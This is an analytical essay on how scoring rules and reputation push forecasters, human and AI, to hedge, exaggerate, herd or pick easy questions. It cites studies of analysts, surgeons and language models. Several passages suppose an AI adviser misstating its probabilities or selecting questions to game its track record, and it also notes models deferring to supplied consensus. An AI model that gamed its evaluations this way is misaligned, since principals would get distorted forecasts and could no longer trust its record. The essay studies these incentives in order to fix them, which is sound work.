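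Witkowski and colleagues give a simple example. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, another believes 90%, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Exaggerating quadruples her chance of winning but worsens her expected Brier score only from 0.160 to 0.183.

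Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, prove that when two forecasters care about both their own score and beating each other, they should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward 0 or 1. Changing the scoring rule won't fully solve the problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can make honesty strictly the best policy in every case only if it picks the winner partly by chance.

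Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games, modeled both the games and what his competitors were likely to submit. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament to estimate how much a forecaster can gain by distorting its forecasts. The tournament had five questions with numerical answers and used the scoring rule of the forecasting platform Metaculus. One forecaster knew the true probability distribution for every question and competed with 30 others of varying skill for a place in the top three. When it forecast honestly, it placed 13.5% of the time, not much better than the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting the mean and spread of its forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting the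 spread on two questions raised it to 17.3%. Over 5,000 simulated tournaments, the gain from the first distortion is well beyond the noise, but the further gain from the second is not. The incentive to distort a single question was much weaker once the tournament had about ten questions.

More questions help only if the outcomes are largely independent. Paleka and colleagues imagine an AI system in September 2024 answering many questions about US politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the 2024 presidential election. An honest system would average over both possible winners, but a system built to top the ranking should pick one and answer every question as if that result were certain.

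Suppose an election is a toss-up, and every question in a forecasting contest has an 80% chance of "yes" if one candidate wins and 20% if the other does. The honest forecast is 50% for every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A system that gambles on the first candidate says 80% for every question, and expects a score of 0.16 if that candidate wins and 0.52 if not. Its average score of 0.34 is much worse, but the system has about an even chance of beating every honest competitor, even with a thousand questions. If many systems enter and some of them gamble, the winner will probably be a gambler who got lucky, and its score will overstate its skill.

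Paleka and colleagues mention the winner of a 2022 contest who admitted to maximizing the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. In 2025, they thought it was unclear whether language models bet consistently on one scenario, because the models' forecasts weren't very consistent with one another. Testing a system over several separate periods would help expose such bets, since the system would have to guess right each time. Training can also produce extreme forecasts even when systems aren't competing.

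### Underconfident intelligence analysts

Mandel and Barnes's study offers some of the best evidence on hedging by people whose advice matters. It examined forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises senior officials. Between March 2005 and December 2011, the analysts attached probabilities to their forecasts on a nine-point scale from 0 to 10 out of 10. The numbers appeared only in internal drafts, while the finished reports used words. Two outside experts later determined what had happened, and 1,514 forecasts had clear outcomes and complete data.

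The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, but they were underconfident. On average, their probabilities were 7.6 percentage points too close to 50%. Mandel and Barnes found that calibration improved most when they raised the analysts' odds to the power 2.2, which turns a forecast of 75% into 92%. This reduced the typical gap between forecasts and observed frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The follow-up study also found underconfidence.

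Career concerns are one possible explanation for the analysts' underconfidence. They had to defend their assessments to managers and skeptical readers, and knew how much an error on an important issue could hurt them. Their underconfidence was indeed greater on the questions that mattered more for policy, with a median of 7.1 points against 4.4 for the rest. Mandel and Barnes also contrast the analysts with the political experts in an earlier study by psychologist Philip Tetlock. Those experts knew their forecasts would remain anonymous, and they were overconfident. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups also answered different questions.

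A Policy Options article on the study gives a simpler explanation, that people who are right most of the time can hardly be overconfident. But then the analysts should have been most underconfident on easy forecasts, and they were more underconfident on hard ones (10.6 points against 4.4). They also made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so they weren't simply playing safe. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the underconfidence comes from a professional norm of being informative without overstating the case. Training could strengthen such a norm because, according to *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, it warns analysts about overconfidence and virtually ignores underconfidence.

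### Caution in language models

Some language models also seem reluctant to give extreme probabilities. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, tested 23 models on Prophet Arena, a benchmark of questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Every model received the same news and market prices before forecasting. The results cover 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sports. The best model, GPT-5, had a Brier score of 0.184, close to the market's 0.187.

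Yang and colleagues compared the models' probabilities with the market's for 100 of these events. The models were usually more cautious, especially near certainty. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability close to 100%, even when the market did, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market more closely.

This comparison includes only propositions that turned out to be true, so higher probabilities always look better in hindsight. A model that gave lower probabilities to all propositions, true or false, would produce the same pattern. Across the full set of events, the strongest models were better calibrated than the market, with average errors of about 4 percentage points compared with the market's 7, so some of their caution may have been justified.

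Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report in *AIA Forecaster* that language models hedge toward 50%, often giving 60% when the true probability is about 85%. Even when the outcome was certain, models often gave 95%, with the explanation that something unexpected might happen. Alur and colleagues think this probably comes from training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, but they don't establish the cause. Their forecasting system corrects for the hedging by moving the probabilities toward 0 or 1, much as Mandel and Barnes did with the analysts' forecasts.

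The same correction doesn't help every system. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), researchers averaged several model forecasts for each question and raised the resulting odds to the power 1.73, which made the Brier score 1.7% worse. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a benchmark of football predictions, found no consistent bias in the average forecasts of seven model versions. Excessive caution therefore seems to depend on the model and how people use it, so evaluators should measure it before correcting for it.

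### Predicting which way an adviser will bend

An adviser may hedge or exaggerate under the same scoring rule, depending on the score it needs. Suppose it has one forecast left to make and believes the event has a 70% chance of happening. If it will keep its contract as long as its Brier penalty is no more than 0.25, saying 50% guarantees success, while honestly saying 70% gives it only a 70% chance. But if it needs a penalty of 0.04 or less to win a new contract, saying 70% can't succeed, since the lowest possible penalty for that forecast is 0.09. Saying at least 80% gives it a 70% chance.

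An adviser is likely to hedge if it would lose more from looking somewhat worse than it would gain from looking better by the same amount. An adviser that fears a bad Brier score will move its stated probability toward 50%, and one whose evaluator is trying to infer its ability will usually move toward the expected answer. If the gain is larger than the loss, the adviser is likely to exaggerate, especially on questions where a bold answer would set it apart from its rivals. An adviser that faces both incentives may end up close to honest, but only because they happen to cancel out.

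This suggests that established advisers will tend to hedge and newcomers to gamble. A company trying to get its AI system noticed has reason to prefer a version with a small chance of topping a leaderboard over one that reliably finishes tenth. Once a government has adopted the system, the company has reason to prefer a more cautious version, because it could lose the contract over a conspicuous mistake and would gain little from another good forecast.

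## Following the consensus

An adviser who wants to avoid a conspicuous mistake can often find a safe answer in what other experts say. *Herding* means moving a report toward other experts' views further than the evidence justifies. Agreement alone doesn't prove herding, because experts may agree for three reasons.

Advisers may agree because they all have good evidence. If nine doctors see a fracture on an X-ray, the tenth will probably see it too. Advisers may also be guessing at one another's evidence, like a tourist who picks the fuller of two restaurants. Or they may fear that being wrong alone would hurt their reputation more than being wrong with everyone else. The person they advise sees the same agreement in each case, but only in the first does every adviser's opinion add evidence.

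### Copying with no reputation at stake

In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can end up copying one another even if nobody is judging them. Economists call this copying an *information cascade*.

Suppose people decide one after another whether to make the same kind of investment, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal that is right 75% of the time, and sees what earlier people chose but not their signals. The first person follows their own signal. The second does too, assuming people trust their own signal when the evidence is evenly balanced.

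If the first two people both invest, the third can infer that both had good signals. Even if the third person's own signal is bad, two good signals and one bad one leave a 75% chance that the investment is good. The third person therefore invests whatever their signal, so the fourth person learns nothing from their choice. The fourth person and everyone after them are in the same position as the third.

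The first two people are both right 56.25% of the time and both wrong 6.25% of the time. Otherwise their choices cancel out and the next pair starts over. So later people end up copying the wrong choice in one case out of ten. A hundred people may then agree because of just two signals, although anyone who could pool all hundred signals would almost never be wrong.

### Being wrong together

John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that, according to worldly wisdom, "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models a version of this idea. Manager A decides whether to invest, and manager B sees A's choice before making the same decision. Both care only about how able others think they are, and neither knows their own ability. Afterwards everyone learns whether the investment was good.

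The crucial assumption is that able managers tend to make the same mistakes, because they look at the same real evidence and it is sometimes misleading, while less able managers make unrelated errors. Moreno de Barreda's lecture slides, *Reputational Herding* (2011), work through a symmetric case in which two able managers always receive the same signal.

Suppose good and bad investments are equally likely, and each manager has a 50% chance of being able. An able manager's signal is right 80% of the time, and a less able manager's signal is a coin flip. If A decides honestly, A's choice reveals A's signal. Suppose A declines to invest, but B has a good signal. The two signals cancel out, so B thinks the investment is as likely to be good as bad.

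If B invests and turns out to be wrong, the evaluator considers four equally likely pairs of managers:

- If both are able, they can't have disagreed, so this case has probability 0.
- If only B is able, B is wrong and A right with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.
- If only A is able, the probability is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.
- If neither is able, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The chance that B is able is therefore 0.10/0.75, or 13%. If B had copied A and both had been wrong, the four probabilities would have been 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.25, and the chance that B is able would have been 0.30/0.65, or 46%. The table shows B's reputation in every case, assuming the evaluator expects B to be honest.

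| B's choice | If B is right | If B is wrong | Average when the signals conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A's | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Different from A's | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

When the signals conflict, copying A gives B a better reputation on average. If both are wrong, the evaluator may conclude that the evidence misled two able people, which economists call sharing the blame. B's reputation is also lower after being right alone than after being right with A, because managers who disagree can't both be able. Keynes's phrase slightly overstates the case here, since B's reputation is still higher after succeeding alone (0.53) than after failing with A (0.46).

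An evaluator who realizes that B always copies learns nothing from B's choice, so B's reputation stays at 0.50, which is still better than the 0.33 that B could expect from honest disagreement. Because B's choice does not reveal B's signal, a principal who consults both managers learns no more than one who consults only A.

Scharfstein and Stein thought herding required these shared errors. In the example, if able managers' errors were independent, B's reputation would depend only on whether B was right. Because the signals cancel out, B would expect 0.45 from either choice and would have nothing to gain by being dishonest.

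*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000), a comment on the original paper, showed that this indifference depends on the investment being exactly as likely to be good as bad. Suppose instead that it has a 55% chance of being good, and A invests after a good signal. If B has a bad signal, the two signals again cancel out, and B's estimate is back to 55%. B expects a reputation of 0.47 from investing and 0.43 from declining, and so copies A even though their errors are independent. With a long enough line of managers, herding is certain to start, whatever the initial odds.

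This can lose the principal money. Suppose a good investment earns 100 and a bad one loses 150. After A's good signal alone, the chance of success is about 69%, and A is right to invest. B's bad signal brings the chance back to 55%, at which investing loses 12.5 on average, but B invests anyway. In a cascade, B would be choosing for their own benefit and would decline. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that a cascade wastes no information when there are only two people, because the second has all of it.

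Managers who have some idea of their own ability behave differently, since disagreeing is a way to show confidence. In the example with even odds, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula implies that B is willing to contradict A if B has private reason to put their own chance of being able at 67% or more. If able managers' errors are independent, 55% is enough. Some less promising managers will then also contradict A to look promising, and the principal gets too much disagreement instead of too little.

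### Young analysts and old economists

If reputation causes herding, advisers with the most to lose from standing out should herd the most. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, tested this prediction on analysts who forecast companies' earnings. They found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, even after allowing for accuracy, over bold ones. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus.

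Young analysts play safe because they already have jobs they could lose, while newcomers in forecasting contests have reason to gamble on long shots because finishing last does them little harm.

Owen Lamont's *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002) reports a similar pattern among economists in *Business Week*'s annual forecasting survey. As they became older and more established, their forecasts moved further from everyone else's and became less accurate. Greater freedom to say what the evidence showed wouldn't by itself explain the loss of accuracy. Some older economists may have exaggerated their differences to attract attention, or trusted their own judgment too much.

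A difference between young and old forecasters doesn't show which group is honest. Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati devised a more direct test in *Who Herds?* (2006). Suppose the consensus forecast for a company's earnings is $1.00 per share, and an analyst says $1.10. If that is the analyst's honest middle estimate, actual earnings should be above $1.10 about as often as below. If the analyst really expected $1.20 and moved the forecast toward the consensus, earnings should be above $1.10 more often than below. The test works even when analysts share information, which would make their forecasts similar without any herding.

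Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts typically exaggerated their differences from the consensus, which is the opposite of herding. Forecasts above the consensus tended to be too high, and those below it too low. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' result, because young analysts could exaggerate less than older ones. But it means that young analysts' staying close to the consensus isn't enough to show that they suppress what they know.

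*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* tries to isolate the effect of reputation by comparing stock analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability. Its model predicts that a better reputation makes analysts less likely to herd, because they trust their own signals more and a mistake hurts them less. The overall results fit this mechanism. Lukyanov and Vlasova's model of safe and risky recommendations predicted more caution as reputation grows, provided failure also becomes more damaging. The models differ on whether a good reputation protects advisers from the consequences of a mistake or gives them more to lose, and the answer may well depend on the profession.

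### Free points from the crowd

An adviser may also copy others because the scoring system rewards it. To allow for hard questions, some forecasting platforms use a relative Brier score, which is a forecaster's Brier score minus the average score of the others on the same question. A negative score means the forecaster beat that average. Sempere and Lawsen prove that, under this system, a forecaster who knows nothing about a question does better by submitting the average of everyone's forecasts than by leaving it blank.

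The proof relies on the fact that the Brier score penalizes large errors disproportionately. If the others' forecasts are pᵢ, their average is p̄ and the outcome is o (1 or 0), then

average of (pᵢ − o)² = (p̄ − o)² + average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

The left-hand side is the others' average penalty, and the first term on the right is the copier's penalty. The copier's penalty is therefore lower by the last term, which measures how much the others disagree and doesn't depend on the outcome. Suppose three people forecast 10%, 20% and 60%, and the copier forecasts their average, 30%. If the event happens, their average penalty is 0.537 and the copier's is 0.490. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.137 and 0.090, so the copier's is lower by 0.047 either way.

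An informed forecaster still scores better on each question by giving an honest forecast. But when the platform adds up the scores, forecasters can gain more by copying the crowd on many questions, because copying takes no work. If the crowd's 30% is well calibrated, someone who did enough research to know the answer for certain would gain about 0.26 on a question like this. Knowing the answers to ten such questions would then add as much to a forecaster's total as copying the crowd on 55.

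Metaculus uses a different score, but it also rewards answering many questions. Sempere and Lawsen write that one of them, a top-50 forecaster there, thought someone who simply copied the community median could reach the top 100 within months. They also found that at least one of the top ten had been less accurate per question than the community forecast. Copying also harms the community forecast, because the average responds more slowly to news when many copied forecasts aren't updated. Sempere and Lawsen don't object to newcomers starting from the community forecast and adjusting it a little, because the adjustments may add information.

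### When language models see other people's views

Two studies from 2026 tested how language models respond to the opinions of financial analysts. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) gave 18 models 8,868 analyst reports on individual companies and asked for a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. Each report was about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long and stated the analyst's rating in its first sentence. Hu and Zhao deleted that sentence in one version and replaced the rating with a false one in another.

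OpenAI's GPT-5.1 agreed with the analyst 87.4% of the time when the rating was deleted, which isn't surprising because the analyst argued for that rating in the rest of the report. Agreement rose to 94.6% when the rating was included. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, it rose from 79.5% to 90.6%. The rating was a single sentence, but including it changed most models' agreement by 5 to 10 percentage points. Even the GPT models sometimes adopted a false rating that contradicted the rest of the report.

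Hu and Zhao then compared the ratings with how the stocks performed. When given the analysts' ratings, nearly all the models were right about 33% of the time, as were the analysts. That is no better than assigning ratings at random in the analysts' proportions, and worse than rating every stock neutral, which would have been right 40% of the time. The analysts rated 72% of the companies bullish and almost none bearish, while 30% of the stocks turned out to be bullish, 40% neutral and 30% bearish. Without the ratings, some models did better than the analysts and others did worse. Removing strongly opinionated sentences from the reports improved accuracy by 2 to 4 points, especially for small models.

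Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, had 13 fairly small models forecast companies' earnings per share from their quarterly filings, either directly or as an adjustment to the analysts' average forecast. The adjusted forecasts looked more professional, since 59.5% of them fell within the range of the analysts' own forecasts, compared with 41.1% of the direct ones. But they were further from the earnings companies later reported. An evaluator who judged the models by whether their forecasts looked reasonable to professionals would have preferred the less accurate version.

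These experiments show that models respond to a consensus, but not why. The models had no reputation to protect in the experiments. They may have treated the analysts' views as evidence, or they may have been trained into agreeing with whatever the user supplies.

Models also give conventional advice when nobody shows them a consensus. Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina described this in a March 2026 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the researchers ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The models had to choose between two strategies, such as using technology to replace workers or to assist them, or favoring short-term or long-term growth.

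The models usually picked the same fashionable side, such as assisting workers. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often made little difference. Detailed descriptions of the company reduced the bias only modestly, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the study. The simulations had no correct answers, so they can't show how often the advice was bad. But good strategy depends on a company's circumstances, and the models' advice changed little in response to them.

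The researchers blame the training data, in which words like "augmentation" have positive associations and words like "commoditization" negative ones. *Mean Articulation Machines* (2026) likewise traces both the strengths and the weaknesses of language models to their sensitivity to how often things appear in their training text. A model can therefore repeat the conventional view without optimizing its record, because it has learned to imitate text in which that view is common. A better scoring rule may change the behavior of an analyst who fears standing out, but it won't change the behavior of a model that repeats its training text unless developers use the score to train or select the model.

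### What an adviser adds

The consensus is usually the best estimate available, since averages of many forecasts tend to beat most individual forecasters. An honest adviser who knows the consensus should take it into account. But a principal who can look up the consensus doesn't need an adviser to repeat it. The adviser's forecast is useful to the extent that it improves the principal's estimate.

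Alur and colleagues ran a test of this kind with their AI system, the AIA Forecaster. They took 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology that closed in April and May 2025, and had the system forecast each one at five different dates. The market price had a Brier score of 0.111, against 0.126 for the AI, so on the usual comparison the AI lost. They then looked for the weighted average of the two that best predicted the outcomes:

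combined forecast = w × AI forecast + (1 − w) × market price.

The best weight on the AI was 0.33, so if the AI's forecast was 30 points above the market price, the best estimate was about 10 points above it. The combined forecast scored 0.106 on questions left out of the fitting, better than either alone. A system that repeated the market price would have scored 0.111, better than the AIA Forecaster, but it would have added no information.

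The 95% confidence interval for the weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47. It may be too narrow if the calculation treated the five forecasts for each market as independent, since they share an outcome. On another set of 76 market questions, the AI beat the market by 0.075 to 0.097, and adding the market price to its forecasts didn't help. But the AI seems to have had the market price when it made those forecasts, so the result doesn't mean the price was uninformative.

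The same calculation can show that an adviser with a poor score is useful. In the disaster example, the adviser who overreacts to the signal (60% after "danger", 3.6% after "safe") has a worse Brier score than one who repeats the base rate of 10%. If 10% is also the consensus, the best weight on the overreacting adviser is 0.33, which gives a combined forecast of 26% after "danger" and 8% after "safe". Its Brier score is 0.082, almost as good as the 0.080 of an adviser who interprets the signal perfectly. The precaution is worth taking above 20%, so the principal makes the right decision after both signals.

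An adviser's record can also depend heavily on having a crowd to copy. On one set of market questions, Alur and colleagues found that showing the market price to a language model without search improved its Brier score from 0.116 to 0.103. Repeating the price would have scored 0.096, so the model's departures from the price made its forecasts worse overall. They warn that access to market prices can hide differences in ability, which is a particular problem if an evaluator wants to know how a system will do on questions with no market.

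## Choosing questions that are easy or resolve soon

An adviser can improve its record while stating every probability honestly if it has some say in which questions it answers and when. This differs from hedging, exaggerating or copying the crowd, which all involve reporting something other than its own best estimate.

### Skipping hard questions

An honest forecast of q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a toss-up and almost zero for a near certainty. Suppose an adviser's average score so far is 0.09. Another answer should improve this average only if

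q(1 − q) < 0.09.

The two sides are equal at q = 0.1 and q = 0.9, and the left-hand side is larger between them. The adviser should therefore answer only when the probability is below 10% or above 90%, even if it knows every probability exactly. This is the first theorem in Sempere and Lawsen's paper on forecasting platforms. The rule becomes stricter as the record improves. Once the average falls to 0.0475, the adviser should refuse every question with a probability between 5% and 95%.

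If an adviser's average Brier score is 0.09, a forecast between 30% and 70% makes the record worse whatever happens, because even the better outcome scores more than 0.3², or 0.09. A forecast of 20% improves the record if the event doesn't happen, because it then scores 0.04, but its expected score is 0.16.

In the disaster example, the honest adviser who says 25% after "danger" and 3.6% after "safe" has an average score of 0.080. If the adviser may decline to answer, it can improve its average to 0.034 by speaking only after "safe" signals. Every forecast it gives is still honest and well calibrated, but it says nothing in the cases where the principal should take the precaution. A principal who knows that the adviser had evidence could read the silence as a warning, but one who thinks the adviser had nothing to report will never take the precaution, and so is no better off than with no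 adviser.

Advisers can also have good reasons to skip questions. A heart specialist, for example, should not give opinions on skin disease. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a now-closed crowd-forecasting program, told participants in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that they could skip questions they couldn't make an informed judgment on. According to its archive, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions. That is about 59 forecasts each, including updates, so the average participant answered at most about 14% of the questions. Two participants' average scores could easily be based on almost entirely different questions.

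### Surgeons who could choose their patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery for individual hospitals and surgeons. The states adjusted the figures for how sick the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases wouldn't look worse. But a surgeon who worried about their published death rate could still turn a patient away.

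David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite studied the effects in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They used records of elderly patients in Medicare, the US public insurance program, from 1987 to 1994, and compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. They looked at patients who had bypass surgery and at everyone admitted with a heart attack. Surgeons can choose their bypass patients but have no control over who has a heart attack, so if only the bypass patients became healthier, selection was the likely reason.

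They did find this. Bypass patients' hospital spending in the year before admission, which they used to measure earlier illness, fell by roughly 4 to 5% relative to other states. Heart attack patients became slightly more likely to have a bypass, by less than one percentage point, and the extra operations went to the healthier ones. The report cards helped match sicker patients with suitable hospitals, but on balance costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients, at least in the first few years.

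In a survey of Pennsylvania doctors that Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein published in 1996, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

The adjustment for sickness didn't prevent this, probably because a surgeon can see risks that the state's data leave out, such as a patient's frailty. An adviser may likewise know that a question is harder than it appears to the evaluator.

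### Rewording the question

An adviser that must address a topic may still influence the exact question. The blog post *Can you cheat the Brier score?* gives an example from Metaculus, where forecasters were predicting whether SpaceX would land people on Mars before 2030. A rival platform could get better scores by asking about 2020 instead, because that answer was much more certain.

A forecaster's expected Brier score (lower is better) is q(1 − q), where q is the event's true probability, plus the square of the forecaster's error. The first term depends only on the question. Suppose a landing has a 20% chance of happening by the later of two dates and a 1% chance by the earlier one. A perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.16 on the later date. Someone who says 6% for the earlier date, six times the true probability, has an expected score of about 0.012.

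An adviser can also make a numerical question easy by its choice of threshold, such as a figure that electric car sales will almost certainly exceed. The most informative threshold is often near the middle of the plausible range, where the best achievable score is about 0.25. Very safe questions also hide overconfidence. An adviser that says 100% for events with a 99% chance has an even chance of still having a perfect score after 69 of them.

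AI developers often make this choice when they decide which test results to publish. Prediction market prices would have scored 0.187 on the questions, mostly about sports, that Yang and colleagues gave to language models, but 0.096 on one of the sets that Alur and colleagues used. The choice of questions can therefore affect a score far more than the differences between good forecasters do. A developer can prefer the test on which its system looks best without intending to deceive anyone.

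### Questions that resolve while the record matters

A question *resolves* when its outcome is known and the forecast can be scored. An adviser hoping for a new contract next year gains nothing from a correct forecast that resolves in ten years, so it has reason to spend its effort on questions that resolve sooner. *Forecasting rules and their flaws*, a list of ways to score forecasters, notes that judging them by profit discourages long-term questions, because a bettor's money is tied up until the question resolves.

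A track record can overrepresent short-term questions even if nobody selects for them, because those come due first. When the grantmaker Open Philanthropy reviewed its own 2,850 predictions, only 743 (26%) had come due, so its score at that point was weak evidence of how well it predicted more distant events.

Early results can also mislead when questions can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. Suppose two advisers forecast the same 100 events, each with a 10% chance of happening in the next ten years. After two years, about two of the events will have happened, and only those questions will have resolved. On them, an honest adviser who said 10% has an average Brier score of 0.81, and one who said 90% has a score of 0.01, where lower is better. After ten years the averages will be about 0.09 and 0.73, but the principal may already have hired the second adviser because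 of the early scores.

This gives an impatient adviser a reason to misstate probabilities too. If a "no" counts only a fraction w as much as a "yes", the adviser wants to minimize

q(1 − p)² + w(1 − q)p²,

and the best forecast is

p = q / (q + w(1 − q)).

With w = 1 this is the honest forecast, and with w = 0 it is 100%. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster who reasoned this way about whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook over antitrust by January 2025. A "yes" would earn the forecaster a lot of points, while a "no" would come only years later, when they probably wouldn't care about the score.

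### Scores that depend on timing

A flawed scoring rule can give even perfectly patient forecasters the same incentive. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, gave forecasters a Brier score for each day a question was open and averaged the scores. If the event happened early, the average covered fewer days, so each day counted for more.

Sempere and Lawsen work through a question that has a 10% chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks and otherwise resolves "no" after a year. A forecaster says p for the first two weeks and 0% after that. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. So w is 2/52, and the best forecast is

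0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 74%.

Saying 74% instead of 10% reduces the expected penalty from 0.081 to 0.026. The incentive is strongest for sudden events that would end the question early. Sempere and Lawsen point out that the full effect could have applied to a two-year question about nuclear war opened at the start of the Cuban missile crisis.

Sempere and Lawsen also give a real example, a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The crowd's probabilities were too high at the beginning, as the rule would encourage, although Sempere and Lawsen doubt that forecasters did this consciously. Since this is only one question, the high probabilities could also have been an ordinary misjudgment.

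The solution is to divide by the number of days the question was scheduled to be open. The first two weeks then count for 2/52 whether or not the question resolves early, and forecasters again get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus was using this method as of August 2026, according to its *Scores FAQ*. A correct forecast on a question that resolves early therefore earns few points, which confuses new users. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw in its public rule, and that its private platform for superforecasters used a proper score. It had raised the problem during an earlier US government tournament, but other participants voted against fixing it. Whether Good Judgment Open has changed its rule since 2021 is unclear.

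Forecasters could also gain by waiting. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, examine the site's relative score, which compares each forecaster with the crowd day by day and in effect gives a zero for days without a forecast. In their example, two people give a 25% chance to something that then happens. The one who forecasts this on both days gets a penalty of 0.5, and the one who waits until the second day gets 0.25. Anyone who expects to do worse than the crowd therefore has a reason to wait until they know more. On the RAND platform, which used the same company's software, forecasters could also quit a question and receive no scores for the remaining days.

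### Experts, quacks and silence

Staying silent can help an adviser's reputation with an evaluator who is judging their ability, even without a scoring rule. Smirnov and Starkov's *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (2026) models an analyst who may make one prediction about an event and chooses when to make it. The analyst is either an expert, who may learn the answer before the event, or a quack, who never learns anything. Only the analyst knows which. The analyst cares about their reputation both before and after the event.

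Smirnov and Starkov look for equilibria in which experts report the answer as soon as they learn it. Experts could wait, so a correct early prediction has to earn a better final reputation than a correct late one. Quacks have to be willing to guess at either time. If they never guessed early, for example, an early prediction would prove that the analyst was an expert, and every quack would want to make one. But if guessing early didn't lower their reputation in the meantime, quacks would never wait, because a lucky early guess earns a better final reputation. Analysts who have made a prediction therefore have a lower reputation until the event than those who have stayed silent.

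Suppose there are two periods, two equally likely answers, and a 50% chance that the analyst is an expert. An expert has a 50% chance of learning the answer in the first period and, failing that, a 50% chance in the second. If the analyst's payoff in each period is the square of the odds that they are an expert, the model gives these reputations:

| Analyst's choice | After the first period | After the event, if right | After the event, if wrong |
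|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts in the first period | 49% | 66% | 0% |
| Predicts in the second period | 51% | 64% | 0% |
| Never predicts | 51% | 56% | 56% |

An analyst who never predicts anything takes no risk and ends up with a better reputation than at the start. Quacks guess only because this payoff makes a very high reputation worth disproportionately more than a fairly good one. Smirnov and Starkov find that without this extra reward, analysts make all their predictions on a single date, so an expert who learns the answer earlier withholds it from the principal until then.

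In the model, early predictions are also more reliable than late ones, because experts make a larger share of them. Several studies have found this pattern in forecasts of company earnings, and they usually attribute it to herding, in which later analysts copy earlier ones. The pattern alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Making selection unprofitable

The simplest remedy is to make every adviser answer the same questions, as Sempere suggests for tournaments in *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*. This removes the gain from skipping hard questions, but also forces specialists to answer questions outside their field. The evaluator also needs to set the deadlines and thresholds, or the adviser can still reword the questions. If the adviser is an AI system and its developer picks the test, requiring the system to answer every question doesn't help.

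Another option is to let advisers skip questions but score those questions anyway. Sempere proposes treating a skipped question as if the forecaster had given the crowd's median forecast. In the disaster example there is no crowd, but the evaluator could use the base rate of 10% instead. The adviser that speaks only after "safe" signals would then average 0.087, worse than the 0.080 it would get by answering every time, so skipping questions would no longer improve its score. However, an adviser that never answers gets the same record as the crowd. The method also gives no credit for the first good forecast on a question, made before there is a crowd to compare it with.

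Schuler and colleagues would instead assign the worst possible score to every day without a forecast, and give later days more weight. Forecasters would then have to enter something early, even if they knew nothing. Their formula still divides by the time the question was actually open. In the earlier example, where the true probability is 10%, the extra weight on later days raises the report that earns the best expected score from 74% to more than 90%.

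Evaluators can also adjust for difficulty by scoring advisers relative to the crowd. The adviser then has reason to look for questions that the crowd gets wrong, which is often where the principal needs help most. But if the evaluator averages these relative scores, the adviser will still skip questions on which it has only a small advantage. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event to which the crowd gives a 5% chance and which a forecaster knows won't happen. Saying 0% beats the crowd by just 0.0025. Good forecasters typically beat it by at least ten times as much, so this answer would lower their average, even though it might be very useful to a principal deciding whether to pay for a precaution.

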